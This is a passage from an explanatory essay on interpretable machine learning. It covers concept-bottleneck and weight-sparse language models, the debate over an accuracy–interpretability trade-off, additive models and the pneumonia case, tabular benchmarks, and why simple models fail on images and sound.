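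A single gate is as easy to read as a test in a decision tree, but two layers of gates can combine four tests, and ten layers can combine 1,024. Logic gates can also encode the camera puzzle from the section on exact explanations, so finding the shortest reason for a decision can be very hard even though every gate is simple.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, explain why logic networks lose accuracy compared with ordinary networks. During training, smooth approximations replace the logic gates, and the signal that guides learning fades as it passes back through them. This limits the network's depth, and adding more gates doesn't reliably close the accuracy gap. Suh and Jha therefore trained logic networks to imitate an ordinary network's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. This improved accuracy by up to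 15% on 20 data sets, with almost no change in size. The ordinary network isn't used after training, so the gates are the whole model, not an approximation of another one. However, Suh and Jha measured only accuracy, operations and size, and assumed that the resulting networks are readable.

### A language model with named concepts

In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues sort readable designs for language models by five principles, including sparsity and alignment with human concepts. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, used concept alignment to build Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a concept bottleneck.

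Madsen and colleagues automated the labeling because nobody could label enough text by hand. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with topics, styles and purposes, producing about 500 million tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left about 33,600 content concepts. They then trained a classifier to label the 1.5 trillion tokens of their training corpus.

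Just before the model chooses a token, its hidden state consists of three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept is a direction multiplied by a concept score. The last step is linear, so the score of any possible next token is the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If the token "goal" has a score of 6, the named concepts might contribute 2, the unnamed ones 3.5 and the remainder 0.5.

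Madsen and colleagues stress that this sum is exact, but it would be exact even if the concepts were random directions, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Exactness therefore doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute, which is what matters. During training, the researchers randomly drop the remainder so that the model can't rely on it, and train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. However, their main measure of coverage counts named and unnamed concepts together. For "goal", it would be 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, although the named concepts account for only a third of the score. The unnamed concepts far outnumber the named ones, and to understand them a reader has to find descriptions for them, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

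The loss in performance is modest. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark results came within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The bottleneck accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues also trained series of smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing. The bottleneck reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. This is good evidence against the idea that readability must reduce performance more as models grow, at least for this kind of readability and up to this size.

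Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names on people. Nine annotators saw only a list of the words most typical of passages with a given concept, and tried to name what they had in common. They considered 55% of the lists recognisable and 17% incoherent. In a second round, people rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The automatic names therefore suit the labelled text, but the study doesn't show that the corresponding variable in the model represents only the named concept.

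To limit leakage, the researchers fed the true labels into the last step at the start of training, then gradually let the model rely on its own scores. A direction can still affect words unrelated to its name. In one of their steering experiments, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made words about publishing less likely, as intended, but also made words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Madsen and colleagues solved this by blocking such increases.

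They acknowledge that their guarantee covers specific questions about an output, not every unit or attention head. A full-sized transformer still computes the concept scores, so a reader can learn that a concept such as contract law made a word more likely, but not how the transformer computed that concept's score.

### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in ordinary networks as too dense for people to decipher easily. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried removing most of the connections, which makes the whole computation easier to trace, not only its last step. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They increased the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest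 models. With so few connections, a unit cannot easily spread a concept across many others.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average output. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

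The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and a second unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A person could explain what each step means and carry it out by hand.

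The researchers understood a second circuit well enough to predict an error before they observed it, a test that few explanations of a neural network have passed. To decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so both answers are right. After 20 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket instead of two. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found this failure on long lists in the complete model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

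These were among the simplest tasks, and studying each of the three circuits by hand took about a day. The circuits also have many connections to the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, most of which play no part in counting brackets. Some units also serve several purposes. A reader who started from the weights, without a task in mind, would probably struggle to find the circuit.

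*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This fraction is more informative than the share of all weights that are readable, which also counts the zeros, since they need no explanation. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, that share is at least 99.9% even when nobody understands any of the others.

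Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect sparse models will never match the most capable models, but hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

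Their other proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The explanation of the ordinary model is therefore post hoc again, and it can only be as faithful as the translation.

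## How much accuracy simple models give up

Most of the networks in the previous section sacrificed accuracy or computing time to be readable, and many researchers think that readable models always have to. Their argument starts from expressivity, the range of functions that a type of model can represent. A linear model can represent only straight-line effects, while a large neural network can approximate almost any function. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity. They argue that the structure of language is so complex and so poorly understood that it calls for highly expressive models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accepted that readable models match opaque ones in some applications, but called the restriction to them "often a severe limitation".

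Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She accepts that deep networks brought large gains on photographs, but says that on structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of ages, debts and blood tests, complicated classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. She criticises a diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

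These positions differ less than they seem to. A more expressive type of model can always fit the training data at least as well as a simpler one, but it may not predict new cases any better. How much the added expressivity helps depends on how complicated the real pattern is, which only experiments can show.

Rudin's examples vary in strength. In data from Broward County, Florida, the short rule list from the first section was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a modern opaque model might still be more accurate than the rule list. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but readable models predicted defaults as well as black boxes did, and an additive model won a prize.

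Her third example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers then read the models and found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this benefit, or the mistakes people make in everyday use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

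Rudin also blames academic publishing for exaggerating the differences, because reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages authors to choose favourable data sets and tune competing methods badly. Papers that propose readable models face the same pressure, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published alongside any new method can favour it unintentionally.

### Many models that are almost equally good

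Rudin offers a reason why accurate readable models might be common. The Rashomon set is the group of models whose accuracy on a given data set is within, say, one percentage point of the best anyone can find. Because data are finite, the set can contain many models that work quite differently. Rudin argues that if it is large and varied enough, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate well, and the simpler function then belongs to the set too.

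Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 borrowers and it classifies 850 correctly. Another sample of 1,000 would typically give a result about 1.1 percentage points higher or lower, so the bank has little reason to prefer a model that scores 85.5%. Noise increases the number of models with similar accuracy. If many defaults follow from illnesses and divorces that no feature records, even the best model will miss them, and a rough rule may capture most of what can be predicted.

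Rosenberger and colleagues prepared 92 bike-rental models that had similar accuracy, even though they had between one and three interaction terms and up to 8, 16 or 256 steps per curve, and some left out the weekday or the wind speed. But they were all additive models, and the researchers kept the most predictive features in every one. The example shows that many readable models can be equally good, but it doesn't show that a readable model can match an opaque one.

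A large set of accurate models need not contain a simple model of the desired kind. Suppose the data are 20 coin tosses and the label is 1 when the number of heads is odd. A decision tree that ignores even one coin does no better than guessing, and a tree that is always right needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, so no small tree is accurate.

Even when a simpler model exists, it may be too large to read. If 50 of the 500 trees in the income model from an earlier section were nearly as accurate as the full model, a reader would still have up to 3,200 rules to read. Rudin presents her argument as a reason to expect readable models, not as a proof, and says they may be hard to find. Her argument is a good reason to search for one, especially when the outcome is noisy.

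### Adding up curves

On tables, the strongest readable competitor is the generalised additive model:

g(expected value of y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. The link function g leaves a quantity such as a price unchanged and converts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome into log odds. Logistic regression is the yes-or-no case in which every curve is a straight line.

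Suppose the constant is 0.5, the income curve has the value 0.4 at 3,000 euros, and the payments curve has the value −1.3 at 1,200 euros. The applicant refused in earlier sections still scores −0.4. But the payments curve can be flat up to 800 euros and fall steeply after that, which a single weight can't represent.

Separate curves cannot represent interactions. Bike rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days, but around midday on days off. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and describes neither. Many additive models therefore include extra terms for selected pairs of features:

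… + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + …

A reader can view each of these as a coloured map, or surface, with one feature on each axis.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used model of this kind. It divides each feature's range into bins, then goes through the features in turn, fitting a very small tree on one feature at a time to correct part of the remaining error. The trees for each feature add up to a single number per bin, so the finished curve is a lookup table. The algorithm then adds the pairs of features that most reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that this can miss pairs in which neither feature is informative alone, as with the two coins in earlier sections.

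### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a hospital data set. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But a separate rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers decided not to use the network because they feared it had learned this too, along with other errors they could not see.

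Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitting an additive model with pairwise terms to data on 14,199 patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time it was visible in the model. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so aggressively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent them home without the care that kept their risk low. Because each term is separate, the researchers could remove or change this one without retraining the rest. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly above that of a random forest.

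Testing accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Removing the asthma term could even lower the measured accuracy while making the model safer. To spot the problem in the curves, someone also had to know that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion might have gone unnoticed.

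### More curves, less readability

To work out a prediction by hand, a reader looks up one value on every curve and adds them up. The number of curves grows in step with the number of features, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster:

| Features | Curves | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

In practice, the algorithm keeps only some of the pairs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that explainable boosting machines used about 15 surfaces on average across 24 real data sets. In a model of bike rentals, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven surfaces. Moving from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m. on a working day therefore lowered predicted rentals by 257 to 430 in most cases, depending on the other features, and no single plot shows this effect.

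The paper proposes conditional curves instead, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off. This adds only about eight curves to a model without interactions. In a test, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour with conditional curves and 34% with surfaces. Even participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert answered 31% correctly with surfaces. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference.

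The model that is easier to read, an additive model without interactions, is also less accurate. Boosted trees beat it on 12 of the 14 data sets with a numerical target and on 5 of the 10 with a yes-or-no target. Conditional curves typically closed about a third of that gap. Surfaces did better than conditional curves on 11 of the 24 data sets and worse on one. Within this family of models, the terms that raise accuracy are also the ones people find hardest to read.

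Krishnamoorthy counted the parts that someone would have to inspect in each model. For boosted trees these are the leaves, for explainable boosting machines the entries in the lookup tables, and for the two compact methods the rules, patterns and single terms. RuleFit takes its rules from many trees, and IAIML-R is Krishnamoorthy's own method. The counts are averages over 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial, while the AUC is for the 24 real ones:

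| Model | Parts to inspect | AUC on real data |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 3,415 | 0.909 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 3,273 | 0.908 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,708 | 0.908 |
| RuleFit | 131 | 0.900 |
| IAIML-R | 122 | 0.900 |

The average explainable boosting machine has 3,273 table entries, nearly twice as many parts as an XGBoost model, which is considered unreadable. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the parts are not equivalent. A person can take in a curve with 200 entries at a glance, but not 200 leaves from different trees. A surface is harder to read than a curve, since 32 bins on each axis make 1,024 entries. A buyer can therefore tell little about a particular machine's readability from its model class, and should ask how many curves and surfaces it has.

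The compact methods remove more than nine tenths of the parts and lose only a little accuracy, less than one percentage point of AUC. But 122 parts are still far more than people could work through in the experiments described earlier.

### Benchmarks on tables

Additive models also perform well on tabular data in larger comparisons. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Their ranking of readability is less convincing, since Billa and colleagues object that its criteria placed decision trees low.

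Billa and colleagues tested which readable models predict best, using 137 data sets with a numerical target and 79 with a yes-or-no target. They limited trees to six tests per path to keep them readable. For numerical targets, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), additive neural networks, and linear models with added products and powers of features. Plain linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour models ranked lowest.

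For yes-or-no targets, explainable boosting machines performed only slightly better than the other methods, most of which had results that were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues also could not predict from a data set's properties which method would do best on it. For such targets, a bank may lose little accuracy by choosing logistic regression or a small tree, but it has to try several models to find out. The study included no opaque models, so it ranks readable models but does not measure how much accuracy they give up relative to opaque ones.

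Most of the evidence for Rudin's position compares readable models with boosted trees or ordinary networks, but pretrained transformers are now the most accurate models for tables. Their developers train them on a huge number of other tables. A bank, for example, then enters its past borrowers, their outcomes and a new applicant together, and the network outputs a prediction, usually without further training. With 1,000 borrowers and 20 features, about 20,000 numbers can influence each prediction. The bank never gets a separate model of its own data that it could read.

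*TabArena* (2025) ranks models on 51 data sets using Elo ratings, with a default random forest set at 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). In the original results, three tuned boosted-tree programs had ratings between 1,409 and 1,475. The explainable boosting machine was not among the top 14 entries, the lowest of which had a rating of 1,388.

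The ranking has changed quickly since. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for the pretrained model Seldon, 94 points behind the leader, LimiX-2-1016, which is also pretrained. Ratings from different years are not strictly comparable, because they depend on which models are compared. TabPFN-v2, a strong pretrained model in 2025, had an average rank of 50.5 among 99 methods on the classification data sets in *TabAbax* (2026), even after tuning.

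Elo ratings count wins, not their size, so a model better by a thousandth on every data set would have an enormous lead. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an idea of the actual margin. A version of TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The advantage extends to lending, one of Rudin's main examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, on 13 of 14 data sets about defaults and on 6 of 7 about the size of the losses.

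If explainable boosting machines roughly match boosted trees, they probably now trail the best models for tabular data by two or three percentage points on average. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from different data sets and measures. The gap may narrow, since readable models can learn from opaque ones. The method with conditional curves already uses boosted trees to find where features interact, and a pretrained model could replace the trees.

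### Images, sound and text

The gap is much larger when the features are pixels or sound measurements. In Cortes and Vapnik's experiments, a classifier with a flat boundary misread 12% of handwritten digits, while the network in Watkin and colleagues' study misread 0.4% on a similar task. Additive models cannot represent some very simple visual patterns, so better training would not close this gap.

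House numbers, for example, can be light on dark or dark on light. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 1, so that a photograph x has the negative 1 − x. For a linear classifier, the scores of the two add up to

(w·x + b) + (w·(1 − x) + b) = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d + 2b

The total does not depend on the photograph x, so it is the same for every digit. It would have to be positive for the classifier to recognise both a 3 and its negative as a 3, and negative for it to reject both a 7 and its negative, so no choice of weights can do both. If every pixel is either black or white, the same argument rules out additive models with a separate curve for each pixel. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would help, because neighbouring pixels that differ in the image also differ in its negative, but even a small image has hundreds of thousands of pairs.

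The same problem arises with sound. A recording may consist of 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. If a steady tone of 500 hertz starts a thousandth of a second later, every measurement changes sign. A linear classifier's scores for the two recordings then add up to 2b, twice its intercept, whatever its weights are. It therefore cannot recognise both as the same note while rejecting both versions of another note.

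Simple models give up less accuracy on text, because words have meanings of their own. Simple models of word counts can work well for tasks such as filtering spam. But "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" have identical counts, so such a model gives both the same output. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would fix this example, but it would make the list of features much longer and still miss connections between distant words.

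For images, Rudin points to prototype networks as an accurate alternative, but only the last step of such a network is readable.

### Features made by hand

A simple model can work if someone first computes better features from the raw data, though much of the difficulty then lies in designing those features. To detect the 500-hertz tone, an engineer can compare the recording with a sine wave and a cosine wave of that frequency, square the two results and add them. The sum measures the strength of the tone and is the same no matter when the tone starts. A single threshold on this sum can then detect the tone, which no linear model of the raw measurements could do.

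The same is true of the tables on which simple models do well. A debt ratio or a count of late payments summarises hundreds of transactions, and someone had to work out that these summaries matter. So when Rudin's condition that the features be meaningful is met, people have already done much of the work. If a deep network can use the raw transactions, a fair comparison should include any accuracy it gains from them.

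A detector of clouds over the Arctic shows how far good features can go. Clouds are hard to distinguish from snow and ice in satellite images, since all of them are white and cold. In *Daytime Arctic Cloud Detection Based on Multi-Angle Satellite Data With Case Studies* (2008), Shi, Yu and colleagues used an instrument that photographs each place from nine angles. From their knowledge of the physics and a long exploration of the data, they derived three features:

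- how well the views from different angles match, since high clouds shift against the ground when the angle changes
- how much the brightness varies within a small area, since ice and snow are often smoother than clouds
- the difference in brightness between a slanted view and the view from directly above, divided by their sum, since clouds and ice scatter light differently

Simple thresholds on these features agreed with experts on 92% of about five million labelled pixels. The two methods in use at the time reached 80% and 83%, and gave no answer for many of the pixels. Shi and colleagues also fitted a curved boundary that provides probabilities. With three features, this boundary needs only ten numbers and can be plotted in full. The features have physical meanings, so the model is also decomposable. The comparison is from 2008 and doesn't show how a modern deep network would perform on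 the same images.

Features of this kind take a lot of work to design, and these three are useful only for this instrument and this question. For everyday photographs, researchers spent years designing general features such as summaries of edges and textures. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, with 1,000 classes of photographs, the best system built on such features failed to include the right answer among its five guesses for 26% of the images. The deep network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) learned its own features from the pixels and failed on 15%. The losing system was not readable either, because it needed many thousands of hand-designed features.
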